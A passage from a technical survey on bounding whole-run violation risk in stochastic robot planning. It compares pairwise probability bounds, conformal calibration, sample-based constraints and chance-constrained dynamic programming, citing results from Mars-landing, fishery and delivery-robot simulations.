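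Hunter's bound extends the idea to steps that are not neighbours. It treats each step as a point and joins the points with lines to form a spanning tree, which connects all the points without a closed loop. The bound adds up the per-step risks and subtracts the overlap along each line. A run that fails at $N$ steps is counted $N$ times in the sum and subtracted at most $N-1$ times, because any $N$ points in the tree have at most $N-1$ lines among them. Every bad run is therefore still counted at least once. Hunter's bound uses the tree with the largest total overlap, which a standard algorithm can find. The formula above is the special case in which the tree is a chain of neighbouring steps.

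Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, compare Hunter's bound with several others. Kounias' bound considers only trees in which one step connects directly to all the rest. Kwerel's bound needs only the sum of the overlaps over all pairs, $S_2$, and subtracts $2S_2/T$ from the sum of the step risks. That is the average overlap of Kounias' trees, so Kwerel's bound is never tighter than Kounias', which uses the best of them. Dawson and Sankoff's bound limits the risk from below, again using only the two sums. For the persistent violations, the bounds are:

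| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Union bound | 1.00 |
| Kwerel | 0.83 |
| Kounias | 0.81 |
| Hunter | 0.109 |
| *True risk* | *0.104* |
| Dawson and Sankoff (lower bound) | 0.056 |

Hunter's best tree here is the chain, because the overlap between two steps shrinks as they get further apart, but the chain isn't always best. Suppose a drone on patrol passes the same pillar at steps 20 and 80. The pillar's position is uncertain, and the drone hits it on both passes in 1% of runs and on neither pass in the rest. A hit counts as a violation but doesn't end the run. No two neighbouring steps are both in violation, so the chain gives 2%, the same as the union bound. A tree that joins step 20 to step 80 gives the true 1%. The full search is therefore worth the extra computation when a route returns to the same hazard.

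Subtracting the overlaps of all the pairs of steps from the sum of the step risks gives a lower bound on the whole-run risk, so it can't show that a plan is safe. A run with three violating steps contains three pairs and counts as $3 - 3 = 0$, and a run with four counts as $4 - 6 = -2$. If 2% of runs are in violation at exactly three steps each and the rest at none, the step risks and the overlaps both add up to 6%, and the calculation gives a risk of zero instead of 2%.

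### How the pairwise bounds perform on robot paths

With normal noise, calculating each overlap requires only the joint distribution of a robot's positions at two steps. Patil and Tanaka tested the bounds on 100 paths through random obstacles, comparing each bound with the collision rate in 100,000 simulated runs per path. Only the planned positions had to avoid the obstacles, and a feedback controller used noisy position measurements to keep the simulated robot near the path.

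| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 40.6 | 0.01 s |
| Kwerel | 38.2 | 2.43 s |
| Kounias | 13.3 | 2.42 s |
| Hunter, neighbouring steps only | 10.3 | 0.18 s |
| Hunter, best tree | 8.6 | 2.41 s |
| Simulation | – | 46.8 s |

The chain of neighbouring steps gives most of the improvement in less than a tenth of the time the best tree takes. For 100 steps, it needs 99 overlaps, whereas the best tree needs all 4,950. Each term in the chain's bound involves only one step or one neighbouring pair, so a planner can add up the bound along a path as it searches. There is little reason to use Kwerel's bound if the individual overlaps are available.

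These paths were very dangerous, however. Patil and Tanaka also calculated the lower bound that subtracts every overlap, replacing negative values with zero, and it was 54.9 points too low on average. A lower bound that is never negative can't be too low by more than the risk itself, so the average collision probability must have been at least about 55%. An upper bound capped at 100% could then be at most about 45 points too high on average. The union bound was 40.6 points too high, so it must have been near 100% for most paths. The test is less informative about paths with a risk near 1%, where a robot will rarely hit two separate obstacles in one run but may still cross the same boundary several times.

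Finer time steps loosen both upper bounds. Patil and Tanaka found that the union bound quickly reached 100%, while the chain bound rose more slowly. Their robot's noise acts directly on its position, so a robot near a boundary crosses it repeatedly. With such noise, making the steps four times shorter roughly quadruples the sum of the step risks but only doubles the expected number of entries. Dawson and Sankoff's lower bound became tighter as the steps got finer, and it remains valid for the continuous motion because a collision at a checked moment is a real collision.

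### Covering the time between steps

A year later, Patil and Tanaka (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, derived bounds that also cover collisions between steps. Their robot follows its plan without feedback, so its deviation from the path is a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk). For each segment of the path, they replace the obstacle with a flat boundary between it and the segment, at distance $d$ from the segment. Let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be the robot's deviation toward that boundary at the start and end of the time interval. The probability of reaching the boundary at any moment in the interval is

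$$P(z_0 \ge d) \;+\; 2\,P(z_0 < d,\; z_1 \ge d).$$

The first term covers runs that are already past the boundary when the interval begins. The factor of 2 comes from the reflection principle. Once a Brownian path touches the boundary, it is equally likely to end the interval on either side, so for every run that ends beyond the boundary, on average one other touches it and ends on the safe side.

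Their simpler bound adds these probabilities over all the intervals. Their tighter bound also subtracts the overlap between neighbouring intervals, as in the chain bound. They can't compute this overlap exactly, so they check only a few points in time within each interval. This never overestimates the overlap, so the result is still a valid upper bound.

They compared these bounds with an earlier one by Ariu and colleagues, which replaces each interval's risk with the risk from the start of the run to the end of that interval. On 100 random paths, the mean simulated risk was 0.27.

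| Method | Mean estimate | Plans not underestimated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound, coarsest time steps | 0.13 | 28% | 0.14 s |
| Union bound, finest time steps | 3.25 | 100% | 2.87 s |
| Ariu and colleagues | 1.24 | 100% | 1.39 s |
| Sum over intervals | 0.93 | 100% | 1.47 s |
| Sum minus neighbouring overlaps | 0.55 | 100% | 2.23 s |

With a time step between the coarsest and the finest, the union bound's average error was almost zero because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. It still underestimated the risk of 41% of the paths. A designer can't choose a time step for its low average error without already knowing the paths' risks from simulation.

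Even the tightest of these bounds was about twice the simulated risk on average. That is a moderate overestimate for a bound that never fell below the simulated risk in the test and took about a fiftieth as long to compute as the simulation. The bound assumes Brownian motion without feedback. A controller that pulls the robot back toward the path breaks the symmetry behind the factor of 2.

### Separating correlated noise into independent parts

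In a linear system with normally distributed noise, the states at all steps jointly follow one normal distribution. Calculating the probability that the whole run stays within its limits usually requires a high-dimensional integral. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) avoids the integral by rewriting the correlated states as combinations of independent normal variables.

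Their planner chooses an interval for each independent quantity. Because the quantities are independent, the probability that they all stay in their intervals is the product of their individual probabilities, and the planner requires this product to be at least $1 - \Delta$. It also requires that the plan violate no boundary as long as every quantity stays in its interval. The whole run is therefore free of violations with probability at least $1 - \Delta$, and the planner doesn't have to divide $\Delta$ among the steps.

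Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard tested the method on two masses joined by a spring and a damper. The positions of the masses had to stay below a limit for 20 steps. They compared the method with a planner that used the union bound and an optimised split of the risk, and simulated each plan 10,000 times.

| Required share of runs without a violation | Independent parts: achieved share | Cost | Union bound: achieved share | Cost |
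|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 598 | 96% | 730 |
| 80% | 91% | 696 | 98% | 788 |

The cost was 18% lower at the 60% requirement and 12% lower at the 80% requirement. On a second example, the pitch control of an F-16, the method also had a lower cost than the union bound, but it took 4.9 seconds on average instead of 1.8. The problem is not convex in general, so the solver may also stop at a plan that is only locally best.

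The method can be more cautious than the union bound, because it has to allow for all the independent quantities reaching the ends of their intervals at once, which can be very unlikely. Suppose there are two steps, each with a limit on one side, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With $\Delta = 1\%$, the method needs a margin of $3.61\sigma$ at both steps, while the union bound with an equal split needs only $2.58\sigma$. If a single unknown, such as an error in the map, decides the whole run, the method is exact and needs $2.33\sigma$ however many steps there are. A designer can solve both versions and use the plan with the better objective value, since both meet the whole-run limit.

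### Limiting the worst moment of each simulated run

Simulating complete runs captures every kind of dependence in the model, including dependence that comes from an unknown constant that stays the same for the whole run. For each simulated run, the planner records the worst value $Z = \max_t g(x_t)$, where $g$ measures how far the state is beyond the boundary. A run with 50 violating steps therefore counts once, the same as a run with one violating step.

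The simplest constraint would limit the share of simulated runs with $Z > 0$. That share changes only when a run crosses the boundary, so it gives a gradient-based optimiser no direction to move in. In *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone instead require the average value-at-risk, which is the mean of $Z$ over the worst share $\Delta$ of runs, to be at most zero.

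With 1,000 runs and $\Delta = 5\%$, the constraint applies to the average of the 50 largest values of $Z$. If that average is at most zero, the smallest of the 50 must be at most zero too. At most 49 runs can then contain a violation, so the whole-run limit holds in the sample. For a general distribution, the constraint requires some number $\tau$ with

$$\tau + \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - \tau,\, 0)\big] \le 0.$$

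If $\tau$ is negative, every run with a violation contributes more than $-\tau$ to the expectation. Because the expectation can be at most $-\tau\Delta$, the probability of a violation is at most $\Delta$. If $\tau$ is zero, no violations can occur. The planner can rewrite the condition as smooth constraints with one extra variable per simulated run, which standard optimisation programs can handle.

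The constraint adds some caution because it limits how severe violations are as well as how often they occur. If $Z$ is normally distributed, a limit of 5% allows violations in only 2.0% of runs. If the tail of $Z$ is exponential, a limit of $\Delta$ allows a violation rate of $0.37\Delta$.

The paper's results for the drone with an unknown payload fit fairly well with the calculation for a normal distribution. The table compares the worst-moment planner with the union-bound planner described earlier.

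| Limit $\Delta$ | Expected violations if $Z$ is normal | Worst-moment planner: violations | Cost | Union-bound planner: violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 76.6 | 1.3% | 69.9 |
| 10% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 54.0 | 2.3% | 61.8 |
| 20% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 48.3 | 3.9% | 54.5 |
| 30% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 46.0 | 6.0% | 50.7 |

At limits of 10% and above, the worst-moment planner lowered the cost by 9% to 13%. At 5%, the union-bound planner had a lower cost and fewer violations. The paper doesn't explain this reversal, but it may be because the worst-moment planner used only 50 simulated runs. At a 5% limit, its constraint depends on the two or three worst runs, and a single extreme run can force a large detour. In the driving simulation, the worst-moment planner had a lower cost at every limit, but only by 3% to 6%.

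Small samples cause a further problem at strict limits. If $\Delta$ times the number of runs is 1 or less, the average over the worst share is the largest value. With 50 runs, limits of 1% and 2% therefore impose the same constraint, that no run may contain a violation. This probably explains why the driving results at the two limits are almost identical, with violations in 0.2% and 0.3% of runs and costs of 56.3 and 56.1. The planner met both limits when the authors simulated its plans 10,000 times, but the 50 runs could not have shown this in advance, because a fixed plan with a risk of 5.8% would still produce no violations in 50 runs 5% of the time.

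The planner can also be much more cautious than the average value-at-risk constraint requires. In a third simulation, a one-legged robot had to jump as far as possible without slipping on ground with uncertain friction. When the planner could let it slip in up to 50% of runs, it slipped in only 7.1% and jumped 0.69 units. With a plan based on average friction, it jumped 1.10 units and slipped in 50.2% of runs. The average value-at-risk of the cautious plan was well below zero, so the constraint allowed more risk than the planner took.

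### Counting the simulated runs that fail

An optimiser that needs no gradients can limit the number of failed runs directly. *CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses one that generates many candidate paths, simulates each against the same set of possible obstacle movements, and heavily penalises any path with too many failures. This avoids the extra caution of the average value-at-risk, but choosing how many failures to allow takes some care.

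If a planner accepts any path that fails in at most 5% of simulated runs, a path with slightly more than 5% risk would pass about half the time. The test therefore gives only about 50% confidence that the risk is within a 5% limit. Brudermüller and colleagues use the binomial distribution to calculate a lower threshold. For 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5%, a path may fail in at most 1 of 100 simulated runs, or 38 of 1,000. With a larger sample, the planner can use more of the allowed risk.

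This calculation assumes that the path does not depend on the simulated runs, but the optimiser picks a path that does well on those particular runs, perhaps partly by luck. Brudermüller and colleagues therefore call the threshold a heuristic when it is used during optimisation. Testing the finished path on new simulated runs restores the guarantee, provided that the designer doesn't keep trying new paths until one passes.

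They tested the method on an obstacle that could be in any of three areas, using 200 simulated positions and repeating the optimisation 1,000 times. With a 5% limit on collision probability, the average probability was 2.6%, and 2.6% of the paths exceeded the limit. With a 20% limit, the average was 16.4%, and 6.9% of the paths exceeded the limit, slightly more than the intended share of 5%. Raising the limit from 5% to 20% reduced the average duration of the movement from 4.7 to 2.8.

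Whole-run simulation is most useful for nonlinear systems and for unknowns that persist throughout a run, which the analytical bounds handle poorly. It requires many runs when the risk limit is very strict. To show with 95% confidence that a fixed plan's risk is at most 1%, the designer needs at least 299 simulated runs without a violation. For a limit of 0.01%, the minimum is about 30,000. The accuracy of the results also depends on how accurately the simulator represents the real system.

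### Calibrating on the largest error in each run

Conformal prediction needs far fewer recorded runs if the designer keeps only one number from each run, the largest prediction error at any step. The ranking rule described earlier then applies to these numbers, with the whole of $\Delta$ in place of a step limit. With probability at least $1-\Delta$, all the errors in a new run stay within the resulting radius. For $\Delta = 1\%$, the designer needs at least 99 recorded runs regardless of the number of steps, whereas calibrating 100 steps separately requires at least 9,999.

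A single radius for all the steps can be far too wide at some of them. Suppose each step adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so that the total error after $t$ steps has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$ cm. Over 100 steps with $\Delta = 1\%$, and with enough data to ignore sampling error, the approximate radii are:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 100 | Average over all steps |
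|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration with the union bound | 3.9 cm | 39 cm | 26 cm |
| Largest error, one radius | 27 cm | 27 cm | 27 cm |
| Largest error, each error divided by $\sqrt{t}$ | 3.4 cm | 34 cm | 23 cm |

The single radius is about seven times too wide at the first step and, on average, slightly wider than the union-bound radius. The fix is to divide each error by its typical size before taking the largest.

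A designer usually doesn't know the typical size of the errors in advance. Cleaveland and co-authors, in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, therefore learn a weight for each step. The score of a run is

$$\max\big(w_1 s_1, \dots, w_T s_T\big), \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_T = 1,$$

where $s_t$ is the error at step $t$. They choose the weights that make the required quantile of this score as small as possible on one set of runs, then calibrate on another. If the calibrated score is $q$, the radius at step $t$ is $q/w_t$, so steps with large errors get small weights and wide radii. Using separate runs for the weights preserves the guarantee.

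The gain in practice can be small. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) used both the weighted method and the union bound to check control policies on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, keeping a car in its lane and flying a drone. They allowed a 10% chance that the true state would leave its predicted region at any step. Of the 1,000 recorded runs, the weighted method used 100 to choose the weights and 900 for calibration. The two methods gave almost the same verified safety in most tasks. The weighted method was better in some, but the union bound was best for a drone flying in two dimensions.

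Ma and colleagues explain that their errors were similar in size at every step, so the best weights were nearly equal, which they say corresponds to the union bound. Even with equal weights, however, the largest-error method gives a smaller radius if large errors usually persist for many steps, because it counts each such run only once. The close agreement between the two methods suggests that large errors at different steps rarely occurred in the same run. Ma and colleagues also had enough data for the union bound. With a 10% allowance, 1,000 runs are enough to calibrate up to 100 steps separately, and at 50 steps the radius is the second-largest recorded error. The largest-error method would have had a clearer advantage with 200 runs or a 1% limit.

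The test also shows that a calibrated region can be far from guaranteeing a strict whole-run limit. For each of 2,000 new starting points, Ma and colleagues predict the reachable states and check whether any is unsafe. Their formula takes the share of starting points that pass and reduces it to allow for sampling error and for the 10% chance of leaving the predicted region. Even if all 2,000 pass, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is only about 83%. The formula also assumes that the 90% coverage holds for each starting point, but conformal calibration guarantees it only on average over starting points.

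The source of the predictions may already supply suitable weights. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a system from noisy measurements, estimates both the state and the spread of its own error at each step. That spread is often wrong when the system is nonlinear or the noise isn't normal. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) uses recorded runs to correct the filter's confidence regions, with guarantees for single steps or for whole runs. The filter's estimates still account for much of the variation in uncertainty from step to step. The recordings must include the true states, which the filter never observes in use, so the designer needs a simulator or more accurate sensors.

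## Planning with the whole-run limit itself

Planning a path with a safety margin fixes most decisions before the run begins. Dynamic programming finds the best action for every state at every step, so a vehicle blown off its route by a gust can take a new route instead of steering back. It also works with obstacles of any shape and noise of any distribution, but in its ordinary form it cannot handle a whole-run limit.

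### Why the current state is not enough

Dynamic programming works backward from the horizon, starting with the cost of ending in each state. For each state one step earlier, it uses those costs to compute the expected cost of each action and keeps the action with the lowest. It repeats this back to the start. The method is fast because it treats all runs that reach the same state at the same step alike. This is valid only if the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the rest of the run, a condition called the Markov property.

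A whole-run limit breaks this condition. Suppose two delivery robots are at the same junction at step 10. One has kept to the path, while the other has already driven over a flower bed, which counts as a violation. A second flower bed lies across the shorter way home. The first robot should go around it. The second should drive across it, because its run already counts as a failure and another violation would not change that. A planner could treat every possible history as a separate state, but with 100 positions and 20 steps there are up to $10^{40}$ histories.

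The limit also links the states, because extra risk in one state leaves less of $\Delta$ for the others, whereas dynamic programming optimises each state separately. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ removes this difficulty. The planner replaces the limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ for a violation, added to the objective, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the resulting policy meets the limit. The adjustment is essential because an arbitrary penalty on failure cannot bound the probability of mission failure (NASA Tech Briefs, 2013).

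### A charge for every violating step

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, replace the whole-run risk with the sum of the step risks. That sum builds up over time just as cost does, so the planner can add the charge to the cost of each step:

$$J_t(x) = \min_u \Big\{ \ell_t(x,u) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ forbidden}] + \mathbb{E}\big[J_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\big] \Big\}.$$

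Here $\ell_t(x,u)$ is the cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$ at step $t$, and $J_t(x)$ is the lowest expected total of costs and charges from then on. For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary dynamic program. A second backward pass gives the sum of the policy's step risks. This sum never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a root-finding method can approximate the smallest $\lambda$ that brings it down to $\Delta$. The policy then meets the whole-run limit because of the union bound.

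A policy can also shift risk between outcomes, taking more of it in runs where staying safe has come to require a large sacrifice in performance. An optimised split of $\Delta$ puts the same limit on the sum of the per-step risks but cannot shift risk in this way.

The main test was a simulated landing on Mars, where mission teams already used such limits. For the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, ground operators decided whether to correct the course before entry by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% and 96% respectively. In the simulation, the lander had three chances to correct its course. It could move its projected landing point by up to 3,000 m, then 20 m, then 6 m. After each correction, a random error shifted that point, with three standard deviations equal to 500 m, 10 m and 2 m. The map was a square of real Martian terrain, 2 km on each side, divided into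 four million cells, and landing in a steep or rocky cell counted as a failure. The planner minimized the distance the rover would then have to drive to visit a set number of scientific targets.

| Risk limit $\Delta$ | Charge $\lambda$ | Risk of the policy | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 m | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 911 m | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

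Making the landing about a hundred times safer added only 7.7 m, or 1.2%, to the expected drive. Nearly all of the increase came between the first and second rows, where the best aiming point moved from the surroundings of one scientific target to smoother ground near another. That move also explains why the second policy used less than a sixth of its allowance. When the charge passes about 800 m, the risk drops from above 0.1% to 0.016%, and no charge produces a risk in between.

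With random target positions and a limit of 0.1%, the search took 16 rounds and 188 seconds on average, on a computer with 2 GB of memory. The same calculation can help design a mission. In a simulated Moon landing with a 10% limit, allowing 100 days for the journey instead of 10 made a steeper arrival possible. This reduced the scatter of landing points and shortened the expected drive from 676.5 m to 648.5 m.

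The Mars study provides little evidence about over-caution, because a lander can hit a rock only at touchdown. If the constraint applied only there, the sum had a single term and the union bound was exact. In a separate test, a vehicle crossed a 100-by-100 grid with five obstacles in 50 steps. Under limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the step risks added up to 8.70%, 0.95% and 0.09%, and violations occurred in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of 10,000 simulated runs. Runs with a violation therefore contained between 1.1 and 1.5 violating steps on average, though the 1.5 figure comes from about six runs. The vehicle could move five cells in a step, which probably kept its violations short.

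### One extra bit of memory

The robots at the junction differed in only one respect that mattered, which was whether a violation had already occurred. Schmid and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, therefore add a single binary variable $b_t$ to the state. It starts at 1 if the first state is safe and changes to 0 for good at the first violation:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_{t+1} \text{ safe}].$$

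At the horizon, $b_T$ is 1 exactly when the whole run was safe, so its expected value is the probability of a run without violations. The pair $(x_t, b_t)$ has the Markov property, and dynamic programming works again:

$$J_T(x,b) = \ell_T(x) - \lambda b, \qquad J_t(x,b) = \min_u \Big\{ \ell_t(x,u) + \mathbb{E}\big[J_{t+1}(x_{t+1}, b_{t+1})\big] \Big\}.$$

A run that ends with $b_T = 1$ receives a reward of $\lambda$. This has the same effect as subtracting $\lambda$ once from the reward of each failed run, however many violating steps it contains.

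The extra variable at most doubles the number of states, and in practice it adds less work than that. Once $b$ is 0, the reward is lost and the best policy is the lowest-cost one, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The planner therefore solves the states with $b = 0$ once and afterwards revisits only the safe states, where $b = 1$. In the paper's tests, the exact method tended to be slightly faster than the method that penalizes every violating step.

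Penalizing every step in violation can lead the planner to the wrong policy, however large the penalty $\lambda$ is. In an example from the same paper, a run has three steps and two policies have equal costs. The first policy has a 10% chance of a violation that lasts all three steps, and the second has a 20% chance of a violation at the last step only. The expected penalties are $0.3\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$, so the planner picks the second policy, which has twice the whole-run risk. Penalizing each run at most once gives $0.1\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$, so the planner picks the first.

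The paper compares the two methods on a steered vehicle and on the fishery described earlier.

| Task | Required safety | Charge per violating step | Charge per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first map (cost) | 90% | 7,580 | 7,260 |
| Vehicle, cheapest area forbidden (cost) | 60% | 5,822 | 4,122 |
| Fishery (catch) | 75% | 121.69 | 130.13 |

In the first and third rows, both policies had the same actual safety, so the differences of 4% and 7% come only from the form of the penalty. In the second row, the older method also used the union bound to judge whether a policy was safe enough. If it had done so in the fishery, no policy would have passed, because a collapse halfway through the 100 steps counts as about 50 violations.

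Another test on the second vehicle map separates the two sources of loss. With a required safety of 10%, the older method's cost was 4,113. Judging its policies by their actual risk reduced the cost to 3,330, and the exact recursion reduced it to 1,522, so most of the loss came from the repeated charge. The safety requirements in these tests are much laxer than those for most safety-critical systems, and Schmid and colleagues note that the loss fades as the required safety approaches 100%, provided that some policy can achieve 100%.

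For runs with no planned end, Cordiano and colleagues add a second marker that equals 1 only at the first violating step. They use it to obtain their sum of first-violation probabilities.

### Two policies and a weighted coin

The planner still has to find the right $\lambda$. Two preliminary calculations deal with the easy cases. If even the safest policy is too risky, no policy can meet the limit. If the cheapest policy is already safe enough, the planner can stop there. Otherwise the search starts between zero and

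$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\text{cost of the safest policy} - \text{cost of the cheapest policy}}{\text{safety of the safest policy} - (1-\Delta)}.$$

The planner solves the recursion for the midpoint of this range, compares the resulting policy's safety with the requirement, and keeps the half that contains the answer. After $M$ rounds, the expected cost is within $\lambda_{\max}/2^{M+2}$ of the optimum if the planner may combine the two policies at the ends of the remaining range.

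It may need to combine them because a small change in $\lambda$ can make the best policy switch from too risky to safer than necessary, as it did on Mars. The remedy is to choose between the two policies at random before the run starts, then follow the chosen one to the end. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, give an example in which a vehicle must reach a target within 15 steps with a probability of at least 60%. At the best $\lambda$, one policy succeeds 64.04% of the time at a cost of 13.57, and another succeeds 51.72% of the time at a cost of 10.45. The safer policy should therefore be chosen with probability

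$$\frac{60 - 51.72}{64.04 - 51.72} = 0.67,$$

which gives a success rate of exactly 60% and an expected cost of 12.55.

Choosing between two policies with a weighted coin is always enough to get the best trade-off between cost and safety. If each policy is a point on a plot of cost against safety, the coin's weight can be set to give any point on the line between the two, and the best achievable trade-offs all lie on such lines or at the policies themselves. Schmid and colleagues proved in 2023 that no policy can do better, even one that remembers the whole history and picks its actions at random at every step. Often a single policy is enough, as in another task in the 2024 paper, where one deterministic policy had a safety of exactly 90.00%.

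Choosing a policy by coin toss meets the limit only when the risk is calculated before the toss. In the example, a third of runs begin under a policy that succeeds barely half the time. An operator who wants every run to meet the limit from its start can use the safer policy every time, which costs 8% more here. On Mars, a coin toss between the two aiming points could have used up the 0.1% allowance, but Ono, Pavone and colleagues' error bound implies that it would have shortened the expected drive by at most 0.67 m.

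### Failing on purpose

A whole-run limit caps the share of runs that fail but doesn't restrict how they fail. If a failed run has a lower cost than a successful one, an optimal policy can deliberately fail as often as the limit allows. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one step and two actions. The first action has a cost of 0 and always leads to a violation. The second has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. The policy must end safely at least 25% of the time.

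If the policy picks the second action with probability $q$, the expected cost is $q$ and the safety is $q/2$. The policy that reaches 25% safety at the lowest expected cost has $q = 1/2$. Half of all runs then fail without an attempt, and another quarter fail despite one. Always making the attempt would double both the safety, to 50%, and the expected cost, to 1.

The multiplier $\lambda$ explains the incentive because it acts as a reward for success. An attempt costs 1 and succeeds half the time, so it is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is above 2. The best policy never tries when $\lambda$ is below 2 and always tries when it is above 2. At exactly 2, both choices are optimal, and choosing between them with a fair coin gives the required 25% chance of success. In longer problems, the optimal policy likewise abandons a run whenever continuing would add more to the expected cost than $\lambda$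 times the chance of success it would preserve.

In the fishery, the exact policy fishes hard early on, and when the stock is close to collapse it catches whatever is left. Penalizing every violating step only delays the collapse, because the policy protects the stock until few steps remain to be penalized and then fishes it out. Even the Mars planner's objective may have created a similar incentive. Its cost map appears to give hazardous ground only the penalty $\lambda$, with no driving distance added. If so, under the 1% limit, a landing site that required more than 725 m of driving to reach its targets counted as worse than a crash.

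This behaviour can be acceptable if a violation does little harm, as when a room is a few degrees too warm. Schmid, Miller and colleagues point out that it makes no sense for an airline, since nobody would count the fuel a crashed aircraft did not burn as a saving. A stricter limit makes deliberate failures rarer but does not remove the incentive. Under a 0.1% limit, an optimal policy could still crash one run in a thousand on purpose.

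### Counting only the cost of successful runs

The remedy in the 2026 paper is to leave failed runs out of the cost. The planner chooses a policy and also a weight $a$ between 0 and 1 for each possible run, then solves

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[a \cdot \text{cost}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[a \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{run safe}]\big] \ge 1 - \Delta.$$

A failed run adds nothing to the left side of the constraint, so its best weight is 0. A failed run with a low objective value therefore no longer lowers the overall objective.

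If the weights were fixed at 1 for every safe run and 0 for every failed one, the policy could lower its cost by making a high-cost safe run fail, which would remove that run's cost from the average. Free weights avoid this problem because the planner can give such a run a weight of 0 without making it fail. In effect, the planner minimises the cost of the lowest-cost safe runs that together make up the required share.

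The drawback is that policies with different safety can tie. In the one-step example, the coin-toss policy with full weight on its safe runs has a weighted cost of 0.25 and just meets the constraint. A policy that always makes the attempt, with half weight on its safe runs, has the same weighted cost and also just meets the constraint, although its actual safety is 50%, compared with 25% for the coin-toss policy. Schmid, Miller and colleagues propose a second optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies. As written, however, it maximises the weighted share of safe runs, which is 25% for both policies here, so the tie remains. Maximising the actual probability of a safe run, with the weighted cost and the constraint held fixed, would break the tie. Ties may matter little in practice, since the researchers found no measurable ones in problems with many steps.

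They tested the remedy on a simulated delivery robot that had to have at least a 60% chance of reaching its target within 15 steps without entering forbidden ground. The objective was to minimize the sum of the speeds it commanded. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery and otherwise took a long, safe route. With the remedy, it took a shorter, riskier route. In 1,000 simulated runs, the sum averaged 19.7 for successful deliveries, compared with 21.8 under the standard policy.

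Results from four other maps, also with a 60% requirement, show the remedy's drawback. Each cell gives the mean cost under the standard policy, followed by the mean cost with the remedy.

| Map | Successful runs | Failed runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 / 16.23 | 0.96 / 6.85 | 9.84 / 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 / 14.31 | 0.68 / 6.75 | 9.46 / 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 / 12.63 | 0.72 / 6.83 | 8.47 / 10.16 |
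| Balls | 9.21 / 7.04 | 0.73 / 4.10 | 5.85 / 5.93 |

Failed runs under the standard policy cost less than 1 on average because the robot barely left its starting point. The remedy reduced the average cost of successful runs by 1% to 24% but raised the average cost of all runs by 1% to 27%. The 1% reduction on the simple map may be noise, since the averages imply that actual success rates varied between about 56% and 62%. A designer can check any policy for deliberate failure by comparing the costs of failed and successful runs, since a much lower cost for failed runs may be a sign of it.

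The remedy also changes the kind of failure. A robot that stays at the depot misses a delivery, whereas failures with the remedy mostly result from risky manoeuvres close to forbidden ground. The requirement in these tests gives missed deliveries and collisions equal weight. If a collision is worse, the standard policy may do less harm, and the designer should set separate limits for the two kinds of failure.

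Relaxing the limit also has different effects with and without the remedy. On a map where a narrow slit offered a shortcut, a looser limit under the standard policy only increased the number of robots that stayed at the start and did not reduce the mean cost of a successful delivery. With the remedy, accepting a success rate of 46% instead of 96% reduced that mean cost from 16.99 to 12.41, because the robot used the slit.

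### What exactness costs to compute

The exact method needs a table with an entry for every state at every step. The safety variable doubles the size of this table, but adding dimensions to the state enlarges it far more. At 50 cells per dimension, and before that doubling, a robot's position on a plane needs 2,500 entries per step, while a drone with three coordinates and three speeds needs 15.6 billion. The Mars planner could handle four million cells because its state had only two dimensions and there were only three corrections.

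The remedy for deliberate failure makes the table even larger, because the planner must also track the cost so far to know which runs to leave out. For the delivery robot, this turned 2,500 positions into 562,500 states. Solving for each value of $\lambda$ took 80 to 110 seconds on a recent desktop computer, so a search over 20 values would take about half an hour.

For systems with a finite number of states, the 2024 paper replaces the search over $\lambda$ with two linear programs. The first finds the best $\lambda$, and the second finds the costs from which the planner builds the two policies. This gives the exact optimum after a finite amount of work, while repeated halving only approaches it. It can still be slow. On a map of 11 by 11 cells with 12 actions and 15 steps, solving took 391 seconds for two of the tasks and 579 seconds for the third.

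For a continuous system, these methods are exact only for the grid that approximates it. In the 2024 tests, the policies met their safety requirements exactly on the grid. When Schmid and colleagues simulated the continuous vehicle, however, safety fell from 90% to 86.35% in one task and from 60% to 55.81% in another. The risk in the first task was therefore 13.65%, over a third higher than the 10% limit.

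Schmid, Miller and colleagues prove a bound on this loss, which a planner can add to the required safety as a reserve. The bound multiplies the number of steps, the area of the safe region, the diameter of a cell and a constant for how sharply the transition probabilities change with position. For the delivery robot's grid, this comes to roughly

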